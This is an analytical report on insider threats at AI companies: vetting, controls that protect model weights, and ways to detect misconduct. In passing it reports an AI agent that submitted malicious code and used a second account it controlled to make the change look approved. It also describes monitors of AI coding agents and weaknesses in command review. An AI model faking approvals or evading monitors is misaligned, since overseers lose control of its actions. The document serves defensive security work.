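Records checks produce fewer false alarms because they look for things that somebody has already written down. British police forces carried out an unusually large check after the serving officer Wayne Couzens murdered Sarah Everard and a review criticised standards in London's police. The government asked police chiefs to check their entire workforce against the national police intelligence database. UK Parliament's *Update on actions to improve police standards and culture* (2024) reports that the forces checked 307,452 officers and staff and referred 461 cases for a decision. Nine led to criminal investigations, 88 to disciplinary investigations, 139 to vetting reviews and 128 to advice from managers, while 97 needed no further action.

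About four in five of the referred cases led to something, a far higher yield than the polygraph's. The check also cast suspicion on only 0.15% of the workforce. But a database holds only what somebody has reported, so the exercise doesn't show how many offenders had nothing recorded against them.

Using old records to predict new offences is harder. According to Dark Reading's *Data Security*, more than 30% of insiders who sabotaged computer systems had been arrested before. But about 30% of American adults have been arrested by the age of 23. If arrests are as common among the public as among saboteurs, an arrest record is almost useless for predicting sabotage. The comparison is rough, because people in technical jobs may have fewer arrests than the public, in which case a record would help somewhat. Yet even if applicants with a record were twice as likely to become saboteurs, at two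 in a thousand instead of one, 998 of every thousand would be harmless.

Present behaviour can be just as ambiguous. Lang gives the example of slurred speech and confusion, which can come from drunkenness or from low blood sugar in a diabetic. Another common warning sign is an attempt to open files outside one's own job. The employee may be a thief, or may want to learn how the rest of the organisation works, which a research laboratory would normally encourage.

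Lang considers espionage too rare to predict with a statistically valid model. He counts just over 200 convicted spies since the Second World War among more than 20 million Americans with clearances, or about one in 100,000. At that rate, the screen in the 5,000-person example would wrongly flag 6,250 people for every spy it caught. Convictions surely understate the number of spies, but if the true number were ten times as high, the screen would still wrongly flag 625 people for every spy it caught.

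### Most known insiders turned after they were hired

A check at hiring can detect only what is true at the time. In 2013, the British government's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) published its Insider Data Collection Study. *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, describing the work of the British security specialist Paul Martin, reports that just 6% of the incidents it studied were deliberate infiltrations. *Personnel Security* (2015), from CPNI's successor, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), draws on the same study to warn employers about staff who joined with no malicious intent and whose loyalties changed later.

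American evidence supports the same conclusion. Lang writes that all but one of the convicted spies in PERSEREC's files appear to have entered government honestly. The exception is Ana Montes, an intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba. The others presumably deserved to pass their first vetting and developed money troubles, grievances or divided loyalties afterwards.

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, PERSEREC, 2017) covers 209 people. Among the 67 who began spying after 1989, about half were at least 40 when they started, twice the proportion in earlier decades, and another third were in their thirties. A check on a recruit in her twenties is a poor guide to what she will want at 45. Circumstances can also change much sooner after hiring. Linwei Ding was discussing a post at a Chinese company about three years after Google hired him, and even a thorough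 investigation when he was hired could not have found a job offer made years later.

Herbig's figures on motive make financial checks look less useful than they once did. Money was a motive for 28% of the recent group, down from 41% and 45% in the two earlier groups, and 68% received no payment. Divided loyalties came second at 22%, followed by disgruntlement and a wish to please someone. Sixty per cent volunteered. Of those who were recruited, 60% were recruited by foreign intelligence services and 40% by family or friends.

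Spies are not typical insiders, though. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) describes a broader collection of more than a thousand malicious insiders. Outsiders had recruited or induced only 14% of them. Only 4.6% showed signs of being disgruntled, which is surprisingly low given how often security advice mentions angry employees, though case files may record moods poorly.

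In a collection of past failures written for people who guard nuclear sites, Bunn and Sagan warn against assuming that background checks solve the insider problem. In 1992, Leonid Smirnov stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a plant in Podolsk, Russia, where he was a trusted employee of many years. Bunn and Sagan also describe how coercion can turn an honest employee into an insider. In 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Opening the vault required two managers, so the thieves kidnapped the families of both. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but he was acquitted. A background check cannot detect a threat to someone's family that nobody has made yet. The robbery also shows that two-party approval can fail when outsiders can coerce both parties.

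### Why caught insiders are a misleading sample

The 6% figure may understate the share of incidents that entry checks address, and so how much the checks are worth. Like the six AI cases, it covers only incidents that came to light, and a professionally trained infiltrator is probably harder to catch than a cashier who steals to pay a gambling debt.

The figure also leaves out people who failed vetting, or who never applied because they expected to fail. Infiltration might be rare because few people attempt it, or because vetting stops most of those who do. Neither the British nor the American study can separate these explanations, because neither includes a comparison group of similar organisations that dropped vetting.

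What an offender intended when they joined is also hard to establish years later, because the best witness is often the offender, who may prefer to be remembered as having started out honest.

The claim that most insiders turn after they are hired still looks sound, because the British and American collections agree on it despite covering very different offences. The exact percentages are much less certain, and nobody has produced equivalent figures for AI companies.

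### Checking people after hiring

Periodic vetting can miss people who change after they are cleared. For decades, the US government reinvestigated holders of Top Secret clearances every five years and relied mainly on them to report their own problems in between. Some convicted spies told investigators that they saw this as a five-year opportunity. A few stepped up their spying, planning to leave before the next review. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people who had taken protected material from the US defence establishment and found that most had kept it up for less than two years, so many could have started and stopped between two reviews.

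Continuous evaluation narrows that gap, but each check repeats the base-rate problem. If a yearly check wrongly flagged 5% of honest staff, and each year's errors were independent, about 23% of them would come under suspicion at least once in five years, or more than 1,100 people in a company of 5,000. Lang recommends that before adding a new data source, an organisation ask whether the data are relevant and reasonably free of errors, how staff will confirm that a record belongs to the right person, and how they will use the data to make lawful decisions. He thinks that businesses, on average, do not yet have continuous vetting that is both fair and cost-effective.

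The information also helps only if somebody acts on it. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009 after years of defending suicide bombers to colleagues and superiors. Bunn and Sagan, drawing on research by Amy Zegart, explain that nobody removed him because the procedure was slow and troublesome and the Army was short of people with his skills. Detailed files on him also stayed at each posting and were destroyed when he moved on, while his formal evaluations were all positive. An AI company that badly needs good engineers, and moves them between teams every few months, could easily create most of the same conditions.

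Automation may ease the shortage of investigators but introduce new errors. After a watchdog criticised understaffing, the Pentagon plans to use AI to check whether professors it funds have ties to China. Sternstein (2026), in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, reports that experts warn a system that misinterprets research partnerships could hide real espionage unless humans make the final judgement.

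### What vetting and trust can still do

Vetting can be useful even if it doesn't predict betrayal. The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening probably had some value in deterring violations, prompting confessions and discouraging unsuitable people from applying. These benefits come from people's belief in the test, so they would exist even if the machine did nothing. But the council warned that managers may also come to believe in the test and relax other precautions.

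Ordinary checks offer similar benefits with less pretence. An infiltrator has to build a convincing history or find a recruit with a clean one, which takes more effort and gives investigators something to test. Checks also screen out clear risks, such as applicants with false identities or those whom a previous employer caught stealing. Some AI work has lacked even this minimum of protection. Anthropic found that many vendors supplying its feedback contractors could not have screened out fairly unsophisticated bad actors.

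The loyalty approach also depends on how an employer treats people after they join. CREST's *Counterproductive Work Behaviour*, from a British centre for security research, describes how bad experiences with managers or colleagues, particularly during reorganisations, can lead from time-wasting to serious sabotage or leaks. Martin therefore recommends "aftercare", which means looking for staff in difficulty and helping them before the difficulty becomes a motive. NPSA gives line managers much of this job because they are often the first to notice a change. In *If you have people, you have an Insider Risk*, it also advises regular communication with staff during disruption. Most of the people an employer helps this way would never have done any harm. With so many false positives, care is much more suitable than punishment, because a false alarm leads only to a conversation and perhaps some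 paid leave.

Martin also cites research linking high trust with lower insider risk. This is a correlation, and low risk may partly cause the trust, since managers find it easier to trust staff when nothing has gone missing. Trust is also a weak way to detect offences. For MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, researchers sent employees three increasingly explicit messages adapted from real approaches by foreign recruiters. No more than 39% reported them, even though these employees had done nothing wrong and were reporting a stranger, which is easier than reporting a friend.

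Bunn and Sagan add that organisations which see their staff as a carefully chosen elite are especially prone to believe that insider threats happen elsewhere. Diamond mines and casinos, by contrast, assume that some employees will steal. A frontier AI company is more like an intelligence agency, because it recruits a small number of very able people and tells them that their work matters to the world. Its managers have good reasons to praise their colleagues' loyalty, which makes it awkward to plan for the few who may be disloyal.

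### Screening at AI companies, and the dispute over nationality

AI companies have been checking staff more closely since at least 2024. That June, the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI had tightened screening of employees and recruits over fears of Chinese espionage, and the investment firm Sequoia had encouraged some of its companies to do the same, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. A year later the newspaper reported further changes at OpenAI, including enhanced vetting, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Abdulrahman Alfozan, who is accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room and denies it, joined the company that same month. Even if the allegation is true, there may have been nothing for a check to find when he applied.

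In April 2026 the Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks asked nine AI and technology companies how they vet and monitor people with privileged access, how many Chinese nationals each employs, and how many of those can reach model weights (Axios, 2026, *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*). In June two senior Republican senators urged the administration to curb Chinese nationals' access to America's national laboratories (IANS, 2026, *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny*). In July former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

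The government could go further and require clearances for staff who handle weights. Investigators could then check intelligence files that no company can see. But under the 1995 order, a clearance requirement would exclude every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. Clearances can also help foreign states identify people worth recruiting. *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment*, published by the country's security service, NZSIS, describes a person who mentioned holding a clearance on social media and then received a lucrative offer from a foreign state's cover company. The person suspected the recruiter was not genuine but continued because the money was good.

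Foreign ties matter in some cases, and a company shouldn't ignore a state that can threaten an employee's parents, but nationality is a crude substitute for asking about such ties. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 staff come from one country, and that each is four times as likely as a colleague to be malicious. On average, half of the 5 malicious insiders would belong to that group. Dismissing all 1,000 would remove two or three malicious insiders along with about 997 honest people, and leave two or three malicious insiders in place. Nobody knows whether the true ratio is one, four or higher. PERSEREC's data can't be used to estimate it because they cover only American citizens. They do show that citizenship by birth is no guarantee of loyalty, since 65% of American spies were native born, according to Secrecy News's account of the 2008 report in the series.

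Critics of such screening say that it is unfair to those 997 and drives talent to competitors, possibly including the country the policy was meant to keep out. The National Research Council also found evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups can show the same bodily responses on a polygraph as liars, so suspicion of a group may generate false evidence against its members. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that risk-based vetting would let American laboratories keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security. In practice, this should mean asking what each person, citizen or not, could access and who could put pressure on them. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021), a study for the libertarian Cato Institute, makes the sensible argument that the benefits of any such policy should exceed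 its costs. The benefits of a blanket ban on one nationality are mostly guesswork, though its costs are fairly visible.

One of Bunn and Sagan's cases is difficult for anyone who rejects all group-based precautions. In 1984, India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, ordered an assault on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple. Officials then suggested posting her Sikh bodyguards only on the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused, saying she could not claim to be secular and remove people from one community. Two of the guards, one of them a long-serving favourite, killed her that October. The officials had a specific, recent reason for concern, but there is no such reason for a general suspicion of Chinese-born engineers. Their proposal would also have reduced the guards' access to her while letting them keep their jobs. An AI company can limit access in this way for everyone, whatever their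 nationality.

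## How can an AI company make its model weights harder to steal?

Stealing a model's weights takes several steps, and a control that reliably blocks any one of them prevents the theft. At the most general level, the crime script has four:

1. Gain access to a system that holds the weights.
2. Obtain a copy.
3. Move the copy out of the company's control.
4. Use it, by running the model on other computers.

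Cornish advised analysts to build scripts from real cases, but there are very few involving model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), counts one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably a second. The script is therefore based mostly on what security specialists think a theft would require.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) uses a similar sequence. It sorts six routes of attack into three phases: getting in, gaining wider permissions, and finding the data and taking it out. Four of the six routes belong to the first phase, which most insiders can skip because the company has already given them a laptop and a login. Anthropic's phases end when the data leaves, but the script's fourth step is worth adding because it is the only one a company can still obstruct after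 that point.

### Ten controls in use at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable controls on its model weights. The table shows which step each control mainly obstructs and which of Clarke's strategies it fits.

| Control | How it works | Step | Effect on a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | Cap the rate at which data can leave sensitive environments | Move out | More effort and risk |
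| Two-party approval | A second employee must agree to each request for access | Gain access | More effort and risk |
| Approved-software list | Staff devices run only programs that the company has approved | Gain access, obtain a copy | More effort |
| Hardware security keys | Logging in requires a physical token | Gain access | More effort |
| Device authorisation | Only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems that contain weights | Gain access | More effort |
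| Cloud storage restrictions | Cloud settings block anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter | Obtain a copy, move out | More effort |
| Short sessions | Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour | Gain access | More effort |
| Network segmentation | Barriers separate environments of different sensitivity | Gain access | More effort |
| Central monitoring | Software searches combined logs for unusual activity | All steps inside the company | More risk |
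| Network source rules | Systems refuse sensitive operations that come from unapproved locations | Gain access, obtain a copy | More effort |

By this count, nine of the ten controls make theft harder and three make it riskier for the thief, but none makes a stolen copy less rewarding. Padayachee found a similar imbalance in general advice on insiders. Anthropic mentions using encryption among its other measures, but the ten controls it highlights all act before the weights have left.

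Several of these controls work mainly against outsiders who have stolen credentials. An employee at her usual desk, with her own laptop and security key, already satisfies the rules on devices, tokens and locations. Two-party approval, egress limits, storage restrictions and monitoring constrain her much more. Even with these in place, Anthropic does not claim that the standard will stop "sophisticated insiders", its term for people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights.

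According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August report lists the same ten controls and attaches caveats to six of them. The public version redacts the caveats and does not identify the six. Keeping weaknesses from potential thieves is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders with little idea how well the controls work.

### Keeping most people away from the file

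The simplest way to obstruct the first two steps is to give fewer people a reason to handle the weights directly. RAND notes that many researchers and engineers need to know a model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but that most uses of the weights do not require free access to the whole file. Someone who wants the model's answers, or its score on a test, can request them from a service without receiving the file. RAND calls such services copy-resistant interfaces and includes rules on permitted interfaces in the third of its five security levels.

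In October 2024 Anthropic planned research tools of this kind, which it said should be "robust" and "user-friendly". Ease of use affects security because researchers who find a tool slow or awkward will ask for an exception, and every exception gives another person access to the file. In May 2025, after introducing more than 100 new controls, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next tasks.

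Some people will still need direct access, for instance to repair a system that serves the model. The company can limit what they can do with it (least privilege) and how long they have it (temporary access). Suppose that 50 engineers have permanent access, which adds up to 438,000 person-hours a year. If each of them needs it for four hours a month, temporary grants would cut the total to 2,400 hours, or about half of one per cent. The risk would not fall by as much, because a determined insider can wait for a legitimate task and act then. Temporary access interferes more with a hasty event decision, in Cornish and Clarke's terms, than with a settled plan. An employee who has just had a bad meeting or sold his shares would have to request access and explain why before he could do anything.

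Controls on devices and storage limit what people can do once they have access. A list of approved software blocks copying programs that the company hasn't reviewed, as well as some malware that employees install by accident. Storage restrictions block the most obvious places to copy files to. A rule that covers only weights would not have stopped Linwei Ding, who took documents, or the copying of code that xAI alleges, so a company has to decide which other files to protect in the same way.

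These measures depend on the company knowing where its copies of the weights are. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit group that is designing protections for AI companies. In a May 2025 talk (Thiergart 2025, *Security*), she reported that AI developers still sometimes kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected them to scale this back. Researchers can take laptops home, so limits on the company's network do little to protect a copy already stored on one.

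### How size protects weights

Weights have an unusual advantage over most secrets, which is that they are enormous. RAND put the weights of frontier models in the terabytes in 2024 and expected them to grow substantially. An egress limit takes advantage of this. If *S* is the size of a file in bytes and *r* is the maximum rate in bits per second, the shortest time in which the file can leave is

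*t* = 8*S* / *r*

because there are eight bits in a byte. For a model of 2 terabytes, 8*S* is 16 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a decent home connection, the transfer takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. At 1 megabit per second it takes about 185 days.

A limit only slows the copying, so its value depends on how soon somebody notices. xAI says it discovered the alleged copying of its files after 17 days. At 100 megabits per second, a thief could have finished copying a 2-terabyte model more than two weeks before then. At 1 megabit per second, the thief would have had about 9% of it, which is probably of little use. But Ding's uploads went on for about a year, which is long enough to copy the whole model even at the slower speed. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" in 2025 and expected to lower them over time until it would be very difficult to remove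 the weights before being detected.

The same limit barely affects text. One megabit per second can carry about 20,000 English words every second, so a system can send out many answers through a connection that is far too narrow for its weights. But a large company serves too many customers for one narrow connection, and it has legitimate reasons to move whole models, such as copying a new one to another data centre. The limits therefore have to apply to the particular systems that hold weights, and large transfers need a separate route with its own approval. Anthropic found that working this out forced it to learn how data was leaving its internal systems, which also made it better at detecting and responding to problems. The job gets harder as a company rents computing from more providers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists this growth, across providers whose security varies in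 quality, as one reason Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect.

File size does not protect training methods, which can be as short as a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart notes. It protects even weights less well if a thief would settle for less than the full file. Engineers routinely compress models by storing each number less precisely, which usually reduces their quality somewhat. Companies also train smaller models, some of which are valuable themselves. The table shows the shortest transfer times for three hypothetical files.

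| File | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 185 days |
| Same model compressed to a quarter of the size, 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 46 days |
| Small model, 100 gigabytes | 2 hours | 9 days |

With a limit of 1 megabit per second and 17 days to discovery, the company would lose all of the small model and more than a third of the compressed one. So it should base its limit on the smallest version worth stealing, and revise it whenever small models improve. Even so, nine days of steady traffic from a system that normally sends only text should look odd to anyone who checks.

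### How much a second person adds

Two-party approval applies at the first step, when an employee requests access to the weights. In the version Anthropic described in 2025, the employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

A thief can succeed with a careless approver as well as a malicious one, so an estimate based only on how often two colleagues would conspire overstates the control's benefit. If one employee in a thousand is malicious, and malicious employees are scattered at random, the chance that both the requester and the approver are malicious is one in a million. Counting only those cases would make the control seem to reduce the likelihood of theft by a factor of a thousand.

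Let *c* be the chance that the approver is an accomplice, and *w* the chance that an honest approver waves through an improper request. The chance that an improper request succeeds is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*w*

Suppose that honest approvers wave through 20% of improper requests. With *c* at one in a thousand, the chance of success is 20.08%, compared with 100% without the control, so the control cuts success about fivefold. Eliminating collusion entirely would only lower the chance to 20%. Past a certain point, then, making collusion rarer achieves almost nothing, and the company should work on lowering *w* instead. If honest approvers waved through 5% of improper requests, the control would cut success almost twentyfold, and at 1% it would cut it about ninetyfold.

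The 20% is an assumption. A company could measure its own rate by occasionally sending approvers improper requests as a test, much as many employers already send staff fake phishing emails. It should also investigate requests that approvers refuse. If a refused requester can try again, and each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of three attempts will succeed about half the time.

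#### Approval fatigue

Honest approvers become careless because nearly every request they see is legitimate. Careful checking almost never finds anything, and it delays a colleague who is waiting. Anthropic has reported a similar problem with its coding tool, Claude Code, which often asks a person to review a command before running it. Anthropic judged this review "weak against even simple attempts" to make a command look relevant to the user's task. It thought the likely cause was that the overwhelming majority of reviews find nothing malicious, so users become less cautious. Most users had also set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

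Requests for access to weights should be much rarer than coding commands and look more serious, so approvers may review them more carefully. Good research tools help keep these requests rare because fewer people need the weights themselves, which gives approvers more time for each request. If a company introduces two-party approval without such tools, its staff may approve dozens of requests a day without reading them.

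A useful request also gives the approver something to check. If it names the fault, the system and the hours needed, the approver can compare it with the fault report, and someone who works on that system will notice if it makes no sense. A request that says only "debugging" is hard to refuse because it has no details to check.

#### Independent approvers

The arithmetic also assumes that the requester cannot influence who approves. Suppose that four-fifths of approvers approve 5% of improper requests and the rest approve 80%. The average is still 20%, but an employee who knows which colleagues are lax and can pick one of them has an 80% chance. If the system assigns approvers at random, the chance returns to 20%. Assigning somebody from another team also makes it less awkward to refuse, because the requester is less likely to be a friend or a boss, though an outsider may understand the request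 less well.

Adding a third person helps only if that person makes a separate judgement. If two approvers each mistakenly approve 20% of bad requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, both would approve only 4%. If each assumes the other has checked, the rate could stay close to 20% or rise. Outsiders can also coerce several people at once, as they did in the Northern Bank robbery.

The approver also has to be a different person from the requester, which a separate account does not guarantee. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an AI agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. An AI company whose agents do much of its routine work has to make sure that a person who did not start the request uses a physical key to approve it.

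### Making a stolen copy worthless

If all these controls fail, the thief reaches the fourth step. RAND names only two things needed to run stolen weights. One is computing power, which it estimated in 2024 to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The other is the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Much of the reward for stealing a model is the difference between what it costs to make and what it costs to run.

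Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as developers check their customers more strictly and defend against distillation (training a rival model on the outputs of a better one). Both measures hinder other ways of getting a model's abilities without its safeguards.

Encryption can make stolen weights almost worthless to a thief who does not also get the key. Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls the machine may then be able to read them. Confidential computing tries to close this gap by tying decryption to particular hardware. The chip first proves its identity and shows that it is running approved software, a process called attestation. A separate system then releases the key only to that chip. The chip decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and encrypts anything sensitive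 again before the rest of the machine can read it. An administrator could then manage the machine without being able to read the weights.

This creates new risks. A key is only a few dozen bytes long, so an egress limit can't protect it, and a person who can authorise a new chip or approve new software may be nearly as dangerous as one who can copy the weights. The key therefore has to stay inside secure hardware, and changes to the lists of approved chips and software have to require two-party approval. Far fewer people should need this sort of access, though, which makes it easier to supervise them closely.

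Hardware protection is mostly unfinished. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, find that current commercial AI chips vary in the protection they offer and still fall short. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a secure area in a separate processor to isolate their memory and verify code. The threat models for commercial chips also exclude physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so AI companies have to press chip makers for them well in advance.

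In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere to rank areas for progress. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights ranked eighth. Neither made the top six for cost-effectiveness, where cheaper projects such as a shared library of security guidance ranked higher.

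In September 2026, a company called OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for locking weights to approved hardware. Its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence in place of proofs from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The demonstration may show that the procedure is coherent, but it provides little evidence about whether the hardware would resist physical tampering by an insider.

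### RAND's security levels and isolated environments

How far a company should go depends on whom it expects to face. RAND's report introduced a scale of five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for this purpose, drawing on interviews with 32 experts, two of them specialists in insider threats. A company at SL1 can stop amateurs. In Thiergart's summary, SL3 deals with more advanced criminal groups or insiders, and SL5 is for a company that a state has made a priority target. In an informal estimate from May 2025, now a year and a half old, she guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some well below that and perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4.

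Others have since tried to turn the levels into detailed standards. In July 2026 NIST, the US government's standards institute, held a workshop whose agenda included a RAND standard for SL3 and the task force's work on SL5 (NIST, 2026). The same month, NIST published a draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which looks for gaps in the protection of AI data centres and makes basic recommendations.

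The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is the most ambitious of these efforts. It assumes an opponent comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Its central measure is an air gap, meaning the network used to develop, train and run the models has no connection to any outside network. Within this network, "weight enclaves" hold the weights themselves. Each enclave sits in a single building and contains as little software as possible, and nothing runs there until someone has tested and signed it. AI models carry out research experiments elsewhere in the air-gapped network, so most of the work stays away from the weights.

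The draft would enforce the egress limit with hardware at the edge of the enclave. This hardware would restrict how fast data could leave even if every other protection had failed, so a thief could not lift the limit by taking over an administrator's account. Staff would have to carry any larger transfer on encrypted drives. The limit could make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites, which the draft acknowledges as an open question. The draft also requires two people to authorise critical operations involving the weights.

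No frontier company works this way today. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for a building that would run finished models at the same security level, with devices that let data travel in only one direction. Running a model is probably easier to isolate than developing one, because the flow of questions and answers is small and predictable, while researchers constantly want new software and data.

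In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to restrict its model weights to air-gapped networks, and that egress limits were a step in this direction. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, which was when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By 19 October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, but the prototype did not yet protect its actual weights. Anthropic built it mostly to find out how much the security measures would reduce productivity, and had not focused on matching physical protections. It had also begun putting some of the necessary controls into production, and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

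Even the SL5 design depends partly on trusting people. The draft divides staff into five tiers, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring for those nearer the weights. Only the top tier may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they must work in pairs. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough for this or would need a government's help.

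## How can an AI company make insider misconduct more likely to be noticed?

Most of Anthropic's published controls on its weights make theft harder, and only three make it riskier for the thief. The risk of getting caught matters most for people whom the controls have to let through, such as an engineer who repairs the systems that hold the weights. A company can't block everything she might misuse without stopping her work, but it can raise the chance that somebody notices misuse. Someone who expects to get caught may decide not to try. If they try anyway, early detection can limit the damage.

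### Why the chance of getting caught matters more than the penalty

If an employee judged a penalty by multiplying its size by the chance of suffering it, a 10% chance of ten years in prison would deter him as much as a 50% chance of two years. A company could then save money on monitoring and rely on an occasional harsh prosecution.

Research on deterrence suggests that the likelihood of being caught matters more than the severity of punishment. Nagin's *Deterrence* (2013), a review for economists, found that changes in police numbers or deployment consistently had deterrent effects, while lengthening already long prison sentences had a modest effect at most. A later Nagin article, also titled *Deterrence*, narrowed the claim, attributing deterrence to the certainty of apprehension rather than the severity of what follows. Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment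 first, its speed second and its severity last, and adds that people's estimates of risk often, but not always, affect how frequently they break rules. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) puts it more strongly, describing the certainty of being caught as "vastly more powerful" than punishment, but it summarises Nagin's work and isn't a separate finding.

An AI company's office is a very different setting from one with police patrols and prison terms. But getting caught should, if anything, matter more at the company, because an employee can lose a well-paid job and a reputation within days, whatever a court decides years later.

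Deterrence also depends on what people believe. *Arrested Development*, an article on perceptions of risk, says deterrence theory rests on the crucial assumption that people's beliefs about the risk of arrest bear some relation to the real risk. Apel, in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, concludes that people know the legal penalties imperfectly but respond to changes in enforcement, especially for behaviour relevant to them. Secret monitoring can't deter theft, though it may help catch a thief. A company should therefore tell staff that it monitors access to weights and follows up what it finds, while keeping the details of its alerts private.

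Some insiders will still be hard to deter. Someone who plans to leave the country cares only about detection before the flight. If the company has an 80% chance of noticing a theft eventually but a 10% chance of noticing it within a week, a thief who leaves after a week faces only the 10% chance. Someone who acts from conviction may accept going to prison. A person whose family is in danger, like the managers in the Northern Bank robbery, will fear the kidnappers more than the employer. For these cases, the company has to use monitoring to interrupt the act, and it also has to give coerced employees a safe way to ask for help.

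### Logs and alerts

An access log records who opened a file or ran a command, on which machine and when. It helps deter misconduct only if each entry can be traced to one person. The thief in the council fraud that Willison describes used machines his colleagues had left unlocked, and a colleague scanned Linwei Ding's badge while Ding was in China. Personal accounts and physical login keys make it less likely that one person's actions will be recorded as another's. They also protect honest staff from being blamed for what somebody else did, which is a good reason to give staff when introducing these measures.

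In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans to bring its main security logs together in one system and have staff check access to model weights and other valuable intellectual property by hand, alongside recurring automated checks. Checking logs matters more than storing them. xAI alleges copying that its software had recorded 17 days before anyone acted on it. An occasional friendly question about an ordinary access ("what did you need this for on Tuesday?") also makes the monitoring credible, because it lets a whole team know that someone reads the logs.

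Similar records can help expose sabotage. By October 2026 Anthropic had built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began adding digital signatures to all the text its models process internally, and these have caught one harmless fault. This kind of check would be more likely than an egress limit to expose a saboteur who secretly replaced a model.

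Anomaly detection looks for activity that departs from a normal pattern, such as a person's own past behaviour or their team's. It can flag a series of actions that look innocent individually, like the repeated questions about meeting rooms that prosecutors describe in the OpenAI recorder case. But honest researchers constantly do unusual things, so it also produces many false alerts, the same base-rate problem that weakens vetting.

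Figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 give an idea of how many alerts monitoring can produce, although they concern a monitor for the company's AI coding agents rather than its human staff. One model reviewed the agents' actions and flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Another removed common kinds of false positive, and software summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. If a transcript takes ten minutes to read, reading all 10,000 would occupy about 42 people full time, so some automatic filtering is unavoidable. In an early test, the flagging model caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks that were meant to be subtle. That is encouraging, but the test measured only whether the model raised flags, which are useful only if someone acts on them.

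Reviewers can wrongly dismiss a valid alert. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how staff dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. The cause may well resemble approval fatigue. A similar remedy should help with alerts about insiders, with reviewers recording why they closed each case and a second person rechecking a random sample.

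### Decoys, cameras and sweeps

A decoy is a file or system that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any attempt to open it is worth asking about. Anthropic's 2024 plans included decoys, among them fake model weights. Decoys raise few false alarms. Suppose a decoy at the earlier company, which had 5 malicious insiders among 5,000 staff, attracts one of the five and also five honest people who are curious or careless. One in six of the people it flags is then malicious, compared with about one in 60 for the vetting screen. The decoy would miss the other four malicious insiders, so decoys can't replace logs.

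Decoys may deter more people than they catch. If a company announces that it uses them but doesn't say where they are, a thief can't be sure that any tempting file is genuine. When someone opens a decoy, the company should first talk to them, to keep the trust of everybody else, since five of those six people meant no harm.

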